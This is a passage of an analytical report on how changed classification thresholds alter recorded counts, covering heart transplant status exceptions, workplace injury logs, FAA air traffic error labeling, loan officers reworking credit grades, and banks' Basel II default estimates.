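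Survival after transplant is equally hard to interpret. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* reports that among recipients who had been on ECMO, survival at 1,000 days rose from 71.1% before the revision to 81.0% after it, while among other recipients it fell from 86.3% to 83.9%. Doctors may have become better at using ECMO, or they may have begun using it on less ill patients. The figures give no sign that the revision seriously harmed recipients, but they cannot show whether the hearts went to the patients who needed them most.

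### Exception requests

A center can also seek a higher status without changing the treatment, by requesting an exception. In the request, it argues that a patient who does not meet the criteria for a status is as urgent as the patients who do. OPTN had expected the additional levels to make such requests rarer. But Golbus, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes*, studied 19,213 patients and found that exceptions rose from 3.4% to 17.8% of first listings, while the share of transplants going to patients with exceptions rose from 10.0% to 32.3%. After the revision, 21% of patients who joined the list by exception had a balloon pump, presumably because many of them fell short of the required measurements.

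The patient gets the requested status as soon as the center submits the form, and a regional board rules on the request afterward. In *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) examined 32,714 requests for 11,508 patients between October 2018 and May 2025. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests. About a quarter of the patients (3,007) received a heart before the board received the form, including 174 whose requests the board later denied. For 163 of those 174, Ahn and colleagues could identify the other patients who might have received the heart but were passed over, 11,374 in total. Within six weeks, 1.4% of the patients passed over had died or become too ill to stay on the list.

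High approval rates could mean that the requests are sound or that the boards are lenient. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, checked the requests against a 50-point risk score that relies mainly on laboratory results and is not used to allocate hearts. In status 2, 41% of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 19% of those who met the standard criteria. The gap was wider in status 1, at 33% against 2%, but partly because the score counts ECMO as a risk factor. In that group, 72% of patients who met the standard criteria were on ECMO, compared with 5% of those with exceptions. The status 2 comparison is fairer because balloon pumps do not count toward the score.

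Most patients with exceptions in the top two statuses nevertheless scored above 40, and in statuses 3 and 4 they generally scored higher than patients who met the criteria. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that patients with exceptions in statuses 1 and 2 died less often than others in the same status. But their death rates were much closer to those of that status than to those of lower ones, so no other status would have fitted them better. Exceptions therefore seem to have corrected some gaps in the criteria but also promoted a sizable minority of less urgent patients. Fatma and colleagues did not read the physicians' written arguments, so they could not tell from the scores which physicians overstated a patient's urgency and which sincerely overestimated it.

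### Corrections since 2020

OPTN first tried to standardize the arguments in status 2 exception requests by including a template in *Guidance and Policy Addressing Adult Heart Allocation*, but the use of exceptions kept growing.

In October 2022 OPTN tightened the rules for renewing a status. Patients with a long-term implanted pump can reach status 3 if they develop a complication, such as a clot in the pump or an infection around it, and centers now had to show at each renewal that the patient still met the original criteria. Kian and Lindblad (2025), in *Amend Adult Heart Status Extension Requirements Two-Year Monitoring Report*, found that renewal forms for clots fell from 699 in the two years before the change to 3 in the two years after. Some of that drop occurred because a renewal now lasted 90 days instead of 14. But the number of patients who waited under the clot criterion also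 fell, from 75 to 13, while the number who waited because of reddened skin around the device rose from 68 to 135. It looks as if patients moved from one category to the other, but the evidence is weak because OPTN rewrote the skin criterion at the same time and several other infection criteria also lost patients.

The balloon pump rule took longer. OPTN's board approved a stricter version in December 2023, and it took effect on September 17, 2025. A center must now show that it tried inotropes before inserting the pump and that they failed to stabilize the patient. Every 14 days, it must also show that the patient still cannot do without the pump. Emergencies are exempt, as are patients in whom the drugs cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The rule also covers pumps that doctors thread into the heart through a blood vessel, such as the Impella, because the committee expected centers to switch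 to them otherwise. Centers had already begun to switch. Colvin and colleagues report that the number of recipients with balloon pumps fell from 952 in 2021 to 791 in 2024, while the number with an Impella rose to 1,103, though better record-keeping explains some of that rise.

Carmack reports that between 65% and 83% of the 2,206 balloon pump listings from the first three years would have failed the new test. This is another estimate of mechanical relabeling, and it is probably too high, because the old forms did not require centers to report inotropes. It also assumes that doctors would have treated the same patients the same way, and the 2018 forecast was wrong because it made the same assumption. Centers can now try the drugs first and insert the pump if the drugs fail, or ask for an exception. According to OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), the committee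 expected exception requests to rise at first. It also chose to pursue reforms of the exception process, and discussed a national board and review before a patient receives the higher status.

The 2018 criteria also made long-term implanted pumps less attractive, because a stable patient with one usually waits in status 4. Transplants among patients with these pumps fell, and OPTN (2025) responded with a higher status for patients who have had one for years. The change is planned for September 2026. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* calculated that if the first phase had applied on June 1, 2025, it would have moved only 2 of the 3,214 patients then on the list to a higher status.

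Parker favors a score built from objective clinical measurements, which doctors cannot raise simply by choosing a more aggressive treatment. The liver allocation system adopted such a score in 2002, and Parker credits it with ending unnecessary stays in intensive care. OPTN had been developing a composite score for hearts, but its board paused the work in July 2025 to address organs going to patients out of sequence.

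## Workplace injury logs and air traffic errors

In the hospital cases, staff gained by making a patient look sicker. People who report incidents usually have the opposite incentive. Employers keep the official logs of their own workers' injuries, and until 2012 managers of American air traffic facilities decided whether their own controllers were to blame when two aircraft came too close together. Both groups looked better when their counts were low. Regulators revised the definitions in both systems, but in the same years they often changed how they collected reports or what happened to the people who made them.

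### What American employers had to record

Since the early 1970s, US employers have had to record work injuries and illnesses, except injuries that need only first aid. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the detailed rules and inspects workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which cannot inspect or punish anyone, collects figures from a sample of employers each year and publishes national totals. *Occupational injury and illness* (Wiatrowski, 2004) reports that OSHA also collects data directly from about 80,000 workplaces and uses them to decide where to send inspectors. Employers who want OSHA to designate them a safe worksite have to meet a benchmark based on the Bureau's figures. Recording many injuries can therefore lead to an inspection or keep an employer from holding that designation.

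The first of two rule changes, in 1995, required employers to send their log data to OSHA by mail or electronically. Previously, they had to show their records on request during a visit (Friedman, 2007). This change did not move a threshold, because the basic definition of a recordable case stayed the same from 1972 through 2001, as Wiatrowski notes. The 2002 revision changed many thresholds at once, raising some and lowering others.

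| | Through 2001 | From 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly bandage on a cut | Medical treatment, so recordable | First aid, so not recordable |
| Single dose of a prescription medicine | Not recordable | Recordable |
| Needle stick with possible contact with another person's blood | Recordable only if it led to treatment, lost or restricted work, or infection | Always recordable |
| Fall in the company parking lot | Presumed unrelated to work | Presumed related to work |
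| Lighter duties on the day of the injury only | Recordable | Not recordable |
| Length of an absence | Working days | Calendar days, up to 180 |

The new way of counting days is the simplest example of mechanical relabeling. A worker who got hurt on a Wednesday and returned the following Tuesday had three days away from work under the old count and five under the new one. The median absence, which had been five or six days since 1995, rose to seven in 2002. Hospitals recorded 11% more injuries in 2002 than in 2001, perhaps because of the needle-stick rule, while restaurants and bars recorded 13% fewer.

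### How much of the decline came from the rules

Recorded injuries and illnesses fell from 6.8 million in 1992 to about 4.4 million in 2003, and Secretaries of Labor cited the decline as evidence that workplaces had become safer. Friedman, summarizing a study written with Forst, attributes most of the decline to the two rule changes. The study used joinpoint regression, which fits a trend line made of straight segments and estimates from the data when the slope changes. Recorded cases fell by 0.5% a year from 1992 to 1994, 3.1% from 1995 to 2000, and 8.3% from 2001 to 2003. If the first trend had continued, the total would have fallen by 407,964. It fell by 2.4 million, and Friedman attributes the other 2 million, or 83% of the decline, to the rule changes.

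The 83% share is probably much too high. Friedman and Forst concluded that employment, productivity, enforcement and sampling error could not explain the decline. But the 83% includes every departure from the 1992–1994 trend, and three annual figures are a weak basis for projecting the next nine years. The study's margin of error for the early trend runs from a 3% annual fall to a 2% annual rise. A steady fall of 3% a year would alone have removed about 1.9 million cases by 2003.

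Sources also disagree about when the 2002 rule began to affect the figures. Friedman argues that it already affected those for 2001, because employers submit each year's figures early in the following year. Wiatrowski, an economist at the Bureau, dates the old rule through the end of 2001, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data* gives January 1, 2002 as the date of the change. By then, recorded cases had fallen to 5.2 million, so about two-thirds of the decline came before the definition changed, and at most a third can be mechanical relabeling.

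Even that third may mostly reflect other causes. The rate per 100 full-time workers fell from 6.1 to 5.7 in 2001, under the old rule, and from 5.7 to 5.3 in 2002, under the new one. The stricter and looser definitions may have roughly canceled each other out, or a real change in injuries may have hidden their effect. Wiatrowski concludes that no one can determine the exact effect, because employers followed the new rules throughout 2002 and nobody could collect figures for that year under the old ones. If a sample of employers had kept both logs in 2002, the Bureau could have compared them directly.

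If the decline before 2002 was an artifact, it came from employers recording fewer of the cases they were supposed to record. Friedman and Forst suspect that employers became more careless or less honest once they no longer expected inspectors to ask for the original records. Hospital data give some support for underrecording. Emergency departments treated about 3.3 million work injuries in 1996 and 3.4 million in 2003, while the total from employers' logs fell from 6.2 million to 4.4 million. However, emergency departments see mainly acute injuries, and the workforce had grown, so a level count still implies a somewhat lower risk per worker.

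There is better evidence that employers leave out many cases in any given year. Rosenman and colleagues, quoted in a reader's comment on Friedman's article, calculated that the national system missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses in Michigan, and as many as 68% when they allowed for cases that none of their sources had caught. As Friedman replied, this concerns the accuracy of the numbers and not their trend, because an undercount that stays at 61% cannot produce a decline.

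Some injuries are missing from the logs because employers have incentives to leave them out. In 1990, Congress's audit office reported that some employers deliberately under-recorded injuries in response to OSHA's inspection policies or to win safety competitions. It also found that others misunderstood the rules or gave record-keeping little attention. Small companies are the least likely to keep proper logs, which seems to reflect neglect more than deliberate under-recording.

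### Britain's move from three days to seven

Until April 2012, British employers had to report an injury that kept a worker from normal duties for more than three days. Since then, the threshold has been more than seven days. Employers must still keep their own records of absences of more than three days, and the separate duty to report "major" injuries did not change that year.

Brightmine's *RIDDOR reporting under review* describes a forecast, made before the change, that was based on the 96,271 over-three-day injuries employers reported in 2009/10. Of these, 27,245 (28%) would not have been reportable under the new threshold. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, later estimated that reports actually fell by around 29%. HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes* also found no discernible change in reports of major injuries.

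This is almost entirely mechanical relabeling. If employers had hurried injured workers back on the seventh day, or recorded eight-day absences as seven, reports should have fallen by clearly more than the forecast. If they had moved cases into the "major" category, that category should have grown. The match with the forecast does not show that the reports were complete, because an employer who ignored the old reporting duty could also ignore the new one. The change did not seem to affect safety itself. Employers told HSE that it had little influence on how they managed health and safety, and few worried that companies would stop acting on the injuries they no longer had to report.

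A second British revision, in October 2013, replaced the list of "major" injuries with a list of "specified" ones and cut the number of reports in that category by about 10%. Some of the cases it removed, such as dislocations and overnight hospital stays, moved to the over-seven-day category, which grew. The new definitions account for this shift.

### Controller error, pilot error or non-event

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs and regulates air traffic control in the United States. Near an airport, its controllers generally have to keep aircraft at least three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. At cruising altitude, the horizontal minimum is five miles. If two aircraft are too close in both directions at once, they have lost separation. The FAA called this an "operational error" if the controller caused it and a "pilot deviation" if the pilot did, and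 an event could be both. If recordings showed the aircraft had stayed far enough apart, the FAA called the case a "non-event".

Managers at the facility where the event took place made the initial decision on how to classify it. Unlike a pilot deviation, an operational error could lead to retraining or suspension for the controller, and it counted toward a limit the FAA set for the facility.

The facility that guides aircraft to and from Dallas-Fort Worth had long avoided the first label. In 2005, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that its managers had for years taken controllers' word on whether they had made an error, although FAA policy required managers to replay the radar and voice recordings. The FAA promised two years of unannounced reviews but carried out the last one in June 2005. After that, its safety office checked some radar data remotely and asked for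 self-assessments from the managers, who reported "100% compliance".

After new complaints from whistleblowers, investigators went back to the recordings. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) found that managers now replayed the recordings but routinely misclassified the events. Between November 2005 and July 2007, they wrongly labeled 39 events as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Fifty-two of these 62 events were operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories. In the other ten, a controller had let an aircraft enter a colleague's airspace without proper coordination. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction for events that were controllers' errors.

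The inspector general found compelling evidence that the managers had done this on purpose. The facility had three radar sensors, and their readings for the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often chose a sensor that showed enough distance instead of the one that fed the controller's screen. They closed some cases by saying that the controller and pilots had coordinated beforehand, when recordings showed that they coordinated after the aircraft were already too close. Regional FAA investigators had told the managers that some of the events were obvious operational errors. From March to July 2007, 8 of the facility's 32 pilot deviations (25%) should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (3%) at similar facilities.

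This is strategic relabeling, although the motive is less clear than in the German birth-weight records. The inspector general ruled out pay as the motive. Raises depended on FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, and only one target concerned operational errors, so a single facility could hardly affect raises. Mills (2013) writes in *Incident Reporting Systems* that facility managers' raises and bonuses were tied to reducing errors, but for Dallas the inspector general's account is more convincing because it is based on a review of the pay rules. The managers did have other reasons to want a low count. In August 2007, FAA gave the facility a regional award based partly on the number of errors. Two managers also said they saw it as their job to find a way within the rules to avoid blaming a controller.

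Dallas seems to have been unusual. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) examined 372 pilot deviations and other events at 13 other facilities and found only three in the wrong category. This does not show that those facilities reported everything, because facilities near airports had no automatic detection and the auditors could examine only events that someone had already noted. Each of these facilities also had to audit two hours of its own radar data a month, and in one six-month period these audits found no operational errors. FAA headquarters then began checking the same data without warning the facilities. In the next three months, the facilities found ten errors and three smaller losses of separation.

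### What the later changes did to the count

In April 2007, the FAA issued a new definition of an operational error, according to *Aviation Safety* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. If two aircraft kept at least 90% of the required distance, the event was now called a "proximity event", a category that replaced the lowest grade of error. Near an airport, two aircraft at the same altitude counted as a proximity event if they were 2.8 miles apart, but still as an error if they were 2.6 miles apart.

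The annual total was 1,338 in fiscal year 2006, 1,391 in 2007 and 1,349 in 2008, although taking these small losses out of the count should have lowered it. Either facilities reported more of the larger errors, or FAA kept including proximity events in the total. The inspector general's 2008 report doesn't make clear which, because it defines an operational error as a loss of more than 10% of the required distance but also lists proximity events as the mildest kind of error. We therefore can't work out the effect of the new category from these totals.

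The next changes left the threshold alone but reduced the consequences of recording an error, much as changing who pays an auditor alters incentives without altering the standard. The FAA announced penalty-free reporting as part of its response to the Dallas findings (Washington Times, 2008). Between July 2008 and September 2010, it introduced a program that let controllers report their own mistakes confidentially, with some protection against suspension or loss of certification. In July 2009 it stopped collecting controllers' names in its central incident database. A year later it abolished the ceilings for individual facilities, which officials told GAO had encouraged supervisors to underreport less serious incidents.

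Reported air traffic errors rose by 53% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010. FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting, through the confidential program and a new automatic detection system for facilities near airports. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) gives two reasons to doubt this. First, errors also rose at the centers that handle high-altitude traffic, which had used automatic detection for years. Second, 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California, where a waiver had let aircraft land side by side with less than the usual distance between them. FAA's safety oversight office revoked the waiver as unsafe in 2010, then relabeled landings already made under it as errors.

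| Operational errors | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centers | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| Facilities near airports | 881 | 1,398 | +59% |
| Facilities near airports, without the 147 relabeled landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |
| All | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |

The relabeled landings account for 23% of the total increase in errors. Without them, errors rose only slightly faster near airports than at the high-altitude centers. If the centers are a fair guide to how much controllers' performance worsened, better reporting near airports explains only about 30 of the 653 additional errors.

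The centers may not be a fair guide, however. Their automatic system detected when aircraft were too close, but a person still had to decide whether to blame the controller, the pilot or nobody. Managers who had less to lose from an operational error may have become more willing to declare one. The FAA had also begun to insist that controllers catch mistakes pilots made when repeating instructions, and counted a failure to do so as an error.

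The severity of the errors gives mixed evidence about why reported errors rose. FAA rated errors from A, the most serious, to C. GAO compared the first three months of 2008 with the same months of 2011 at facilities near airports. Category C errors increased by 135% and Category B errors fell by 5%, as expected if people had started to report small errors they used to leave out. But Category A errors rose from 5 to 14, which suggests that some of the danger was new. The Department of Transportation said it was unclear whether the rise in 2010 came from more errors or better reporting.

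Neither remedy can have directly added many errors to the 2010 count. About half of the events controllers reported in the confidential program never reached the official database. A confidential report also met most of a controller's duty to report, so the program may have kept some errors out of the official count. The automatic system was in place at 150 facilities by 2010, but those that used it ran it for only about two hours a month, as an audit tool.

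The count barely changed in fiscal year 2011, at 1,895, but only because FAA decided not to count 157 takeoffs and landings as errors. Controllers in Charlotte had cleared them that August while a disabled airliner stood partly inside the protected area around a runway. FAA first classified them as runway incursions, which count as operational errors when a controller causes them. Senior officials then decided that the definition did not apply and that safety had not suffered, and reclassified all 157 as non-events. Otherwise the total would have been 2,052.

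On January 30, 2012, FAA moved the investigation of these events from the facilities to three regional offices, which began to use the automatic system's alerts. Mills reports that confirmed losses of separation rose from 1,895 in fiscal year 2011 to 4,394 in 2012. FAA attributed the doubling to automatic recording, according to Aviation Today (2013). That is probably the main reason, since a real doubling in one year is hard to believe. But the inspector general gives 1,895 as the number of controllers' errors alone, so the later figure may be higher partly because it includes pilots' errors. The managers who used to classify the events also lost that power that year.

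FAA still needed a threshold after detection became automatic. It estimated that the system would produce another 600 to 900 reports a day, and the regional offices had 16 people to investigate them. These staff investigated only the cases in which the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance (2.1 miles where the minimum was three). The equipment could detect nearly every loss of separation, but the official count still depended on which alerts FAA chose to examine.

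The FAA could have isolated the effect of automatic detection by running the system on recordings from before 2012 and comparing the results with what facilities had reported at the time. But facilities near airports kept radar data for only 45 days, and high-altitude centers for only 15. In the inspector general's 2009 audit, the data for four pilot deviations were already gone, so the auditors could not tell whether a controller had been partly to blame.

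## Banks that grade their own borrowers

A bank that lends to thousands of people usually sorts them with an internal credit rating. A loan officer types in facts about the applicant, such as income, rent and existing debts, and a statistical model combines them with the applicant's payment history to produce a grade. The bank may lend if the grade meets a cut-off. The formula is the same for everyone, so an officer can't win approval by pleading an applicant's case, but the officer still supplies some of the facts. At one large European bank, officers could revise those facts after a rejection. The official records kept only the final version, but a little-used risk management system that most officers did not know about stored every attempt.

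Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made under the bank's grading system between May 2008 and June 2010. Grades ran from 1, the best, to 24. Loan officers had little influence over some parts of the grade, such as the credit bureau score or the customer's account activity. Another part depended on the income, costs, assets and debts they entered. An officer could not overrule a rejection but could change an entry and request a new grade. The bank later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans.

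Officers had good reason to try again. They could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times the gain from improving a grade by one step, so getting an application past the cut-off mattered far more than raising its grade further. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week.

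The archive shows what one officer did on the afternoon of May 4, 2009, with an application for €4,000. The cut-off was 11.

| Time | Debts entered | Monthly income entered | Grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14:28 | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15:00 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
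| 4:16:23 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Loan made |

The officer replaced €10,000 with €19,000, then changed it back less than a minute later when the higher figure failed. Berg and colleagues chose this case because it is blatant, and most re-entries are harder to interpret.

### Moving the cut-off from 14 to 11

Until the end of 2008, the bank accepted applicants with a grade of 14 or better. On January 1, 2009, it tightened the cut-off to 11 because it was worried about the European economy. It did not change the rating model, the bonus scheme or the officers' sales targets, so this case comes closer than the medical and incident-reporting ones to changing only the threshold. But officers came under more pressure, because they had to meet the same targets with fewer eligible customers.

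Under the new cut-off, 19,227 applications, or 11%, received a first grade of 12, 13 or 14. The bank would have accepted these applications a few months earlier, so rejecting them was mechanical relabeling. The officers then began reworking them.

| First grade | Average attempts, cut-off at 14 | Average attempts, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
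| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

When the cut-off moved, the jump in attempts moved with it, as bunching does when it reflects the consequences of a label. Officers also made fewer attempts on applications graded 15, which were now four steps short of the cut-off instead of one.

The first grades did not cluster on the passing side of either cut-off. Officers therefore seem to have entered the facts honestly at first and changed them only after a rejection, so the first grade is a reasonable record of the applicant's risk. By the last attempt, about 16% of the applications that had failed at first had passed, while only 0.4% of those that had passed at first had failed. Honest corrections should go in both directions, but most passing applications were well clear of the cut-off, so a correction would rarely have made them fail. Honest corrections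 therefore explain some of the imbalance.

### Corrected entries or convenient ones

Officers could also reasonably have checked a form for mistakes after a rejection. If they did, the final grade should have been more accurate than the first, and loans with many attempts should have defaulted no more often than other loans with the same final grade. To test this, Berg and colleagues compared defaults in the first 12 months.

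| Final grade | One or two attempts | Three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14, when the cut-off was 14 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 11, when the cut-off was 14 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 11, when the cut-off was 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

The differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant, but the difference in the middle row is not. Repeated attempts on a loan graded 11 were therefore a clear warning only after 11 became the last passing grade. The table probably understates the problem, because the group with one or two attempts includes loans that an officer got through with a single false entry.

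The details of the changes are also evidence against honest correction. The first grade predicted defaults, but the change between the first and last grades did not improve the prediction. Loans failed more often when officers spent less time on each attempt. Reductions in debts and costs predicted defaults, whereas increases in income and assets did not. Officers needed documents to add income, but they could lower a customer's recorded debts by leaving some out. An officer who looked only for mistakes that hurt the applicant could have raised the default rate a little without entering anything false, but the changes in grade should then have helped predict who would repay.

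Most of the excess near the cut-off therefore looks like strategic relabeling. According to the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it toward the end of the year. The manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Default records still can't show what an officer believed. Some officers may have wrongly thought the model was too harsh on a customer. The interest rate doesn't show what they believed either, because the bank set it from the same grade, so a false entry also lowered the rate. Evidence of a lender's private estimate has to come from a decision in which the lender would lose money by relying on a false number.

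### Capital rules based on a bank's own estimates

German banks made such decisions when they lent to companies. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Under the older rules, a bank generally needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, however risky the company was. Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, allowed banks to base the requirement on their own estimate of how likely the company was to default within a year. A bank that reported a probability of 0.54% needed about €6.09 of capital per €100, compared with about €5.19 at 0.38%.

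A formula turns each reported probability into a capital requirement, so the system has no single cut-off and even a small reduction in the probability lowers the requirement. The reform gave banks a financial stake in their estimates but did not change what they were supposed to estimate.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 mostly large banks that chose the new rules. Supervisors had to approve a bank's model for each loan portfolio before the bank could switch that portfolio to the new rules, and the process took years. So between 2008 and 2012, many of these banks held some loans whose capital requirement depended on their own estimates and others whose requirement did not. The banks reported a probability of default for both.

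| Average, 2008–2012 | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual defaults within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks somewhat overstated the risk when the estimate did not affect their capital, and understated it by about a third when it did. The understatement appears in each of the five years.

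These averages could reflect differences between the companies in the two groups. To rule this out, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed in the same year from two banks, only one of which had switched the relevant portfolio. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, since German loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. The reported probability was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital.

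### What a price reveals about a private estimate

Suppose a bank makes 100 one-year loans of equal size and expects two borrowers to default. If it assumes it will lose 45% of each defaulted loan, a standard assumption in the Basel formula, it expects to lose 0.9% of everything it has lent. The interest it charges has to cover that loss as well as its borrowing costs, expenses and profit. If it expects only one default, the loss to cover is 0.45%. A bank that considers a group of companies riskier will therefore charge them more, if nothing else differs.

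The bank can save capital by giving the supervisor a low estimate. But if it used the same estimate to set the interest rate, it would not earn enough to cover the defaults. If it used an estimate that was too high, it would lose customers to competitors. It therefore has a reason to base the rate on the defaults it expects. The supervisors in this case did not see the interest rates on individual loans, so banks had no reason to make their rates match their reports.

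If the banks had believed the figures in the table, they would have charged less for the loans in the right-hand column. A reported probability of default that is 0.9 percentage points lower, with a 45% loss on each default, justifies an interest rate about 0.4 points lower. The banks instead charged about 0.8 points more. The cost of capital can't explain the higher rate, because these loans required less capital. For loans to the same company in the same year, the rate was between 1 and 2 points higher when the estimate affected the bank's capital.

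Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to showing a label that changed while the judgment did not. Outsiders had to go back to the evidence to check a hospital's sepsis code or a Dallas manager's "pilot deviation", and that evidence mainly showed what the assessor should have concluded. An interest rate records what the bank itself expected, and the bank set it at the time with its own money at risk.

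It is a rough record, however. Actual defaults in the two groups differed by only 0.4 percentage points, which would justify a difference of about 0.2 points in interest rates. Most of the 0.8-point gap in interest rates must have had other causes, such as the terms of the loans, the banks' bargaining power or errors in the data. Banks did not report their rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from how each loan's balance fell and the total interest each company paid. They could do this for only 11,759 of about 297,000 yearly loan records, and the comparison within the same company uses 1,677.

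That comparison is also weakened by differences in loan terms. A company is equally likely to default whichever bank it borrows from, so a higher interest rate at one bank may mean that the bank expected to lose more money in a default. Behn and colleagues controlled for loan size and collateral, but not for every difference in terms. The direction of the gap is good evidence that banks did not consider these loans safer, but its size can't be used to calculate the default probability they privately had in mind.

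Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, used prices in a similar way to study American loans that several banks had made jointly. They found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other lenders on the same loan. These banks' risk estimates also explained loan prices less well, as one would expect if the banks set prices using information they left out of their reports. The difference in reported default probability could reach one percentage point across a bank's whole portfolio.

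### Could the German banks have been honestly wrong?

The financial crisis does not seem to explain the low estimates for switched loans. Models built on data from good years tend to underestimate defaults in bad ones, but the same banks' estimates for loans that had not yet switched were not too low in those years, and their estimates for switched loans stayed too low after the economy recovered. Crude modeling does not seem to explain them either, since the approved models were slightly better at predicting which companies would default.

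Banks might instead have switched the portfolios with the most flattering models first, but they had limited room to do so, because supervisors examined each model and a bank had to move the whole portfolio permanently. Behn and colleagues also found that, among loans under the new rules, banks understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, on those made in the 12 months after the reform than on those made in the 12 months before. Loans still under the old rules showed no such difference. The timing of the loans is stronger evidence that flattering models weren't the whole explanation, because they should have led to a similar understatement on older and newer loans.

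When Behn and colleagues followed borrowers whose loans moved to the new rules, they found no significant fall in the reported probability of default. The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing customers, which supervisors would have noticed. A bank can more easily understate the risk of a new loan, for example by leaving out an unfavorable impression of the company's managers, because there is no earlier estimate to compare it with.

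The concentration in new loans also fits an innocent explanation called the winner's curse. Every model underestimates the risk of some companies by chance. Under the new rules, a bank whose model makes this mistake needs less capital to lend to the company, so it can make a better offer and win the business. The banks that lost had more accurate estimates, but those never enter the data. Lending did grow about 8% more in the portfolios that had switched. But a bank that sincerely thought a company was safe should have won its business with a low interest rate, and the rates on these loans were high. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this explanation out, but they take the high rates as a sign that banks knew they were underreporting risk.

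A harder objection is that the price may have contained newer information than the reported estimate. Banks could change their prices at once but needed permission to change an approved model, and supervisors might ask them to revise a model that staff overrode too often. The two numbers may also have come from different departments, with nobody at the bank considering both. Behn and colleagues tested this by looking at banks that estimated more of the formula's inputs themselves. Those banks had lower capital requirements and higher losses, which suggests that extra freedom made the reports worse. The test is weak because most of these differences were not statistically significant in the more detailed analysis. In three of the five years, the banks with less freedom understated the probability of default by more.

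The understatement varied with the bank's need for capital, which rigid models would not explain. For the same company in the same year, a bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point higher reported a probability of default about 2% higher. The gap also seemed smaller for the few companies rated by an outside agency, where supervisors could compare the bank's figure with the agency's rating.

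The errors were largest where understating risk saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Part of that gap would appear even with unbiased models, because a group chosen for its low estimates will include many companies whose risk the models underestimated by chance. The same caution applies to the study's estimate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital if the formula had used actual defaults, since about €24 billion of that comes from this quarter of the loans.

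Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Managers need not have ordered anyone to falsify an estimate if model builders and loan officers knew which unfavorable facts would increase the capital the bank had to hold. Regulators have since agreed on Basel III rules that raise the minimum probability of default a bank may report for some loans and limit how far its own estimates can reduce its capital requirement below the standard one. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

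## The 2010 change of scale in municipal bond ratings

Banks mostly keep their internal grades to themselves and their supervisors, but credit rating agencies publish theirs. Investors who have never looked at a city's accounts use the published grade to decide whether to lend to it and at what rate. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* (Beatty, Gillette and colleagues, 2019) reports that two agencies raised the grades of more than half a million American municipal bonds in the spring of 2010. The agencies announced that their opinion of the borrowers had not changed. They had openly relabeled the bonds, so any effects depended on how other people read the new grades.

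Municipal bonds are loans that investors make to states, cities, school districts and other public bodies. The three dominant agencies that grade them are Moody's, Fitch and Standard & Poor's (S&P). Moody's investment-grade ratings run from Aaa, the safest, through Aa1, Aa2, Aa3, A1 and so on down to Baa3. Agencies call each step a notch.

### Why cities faced a stricter scale

Moody's had used a separate scale for municipal bonds since 1918, according to a press release that Bond Accountability Commission 2 (2010) reproduced. Its global scale, for companies and national governments, measured expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money lenders would lose in a default. The municipal scale measured how close a borrower was to distress. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, describe this as the likelihood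 that the borrower would need extraordinary help from a higher level of government to avoid default. A city that might need a rescue could therefore get a low grade even if its lenders would almost certainly be repaid.

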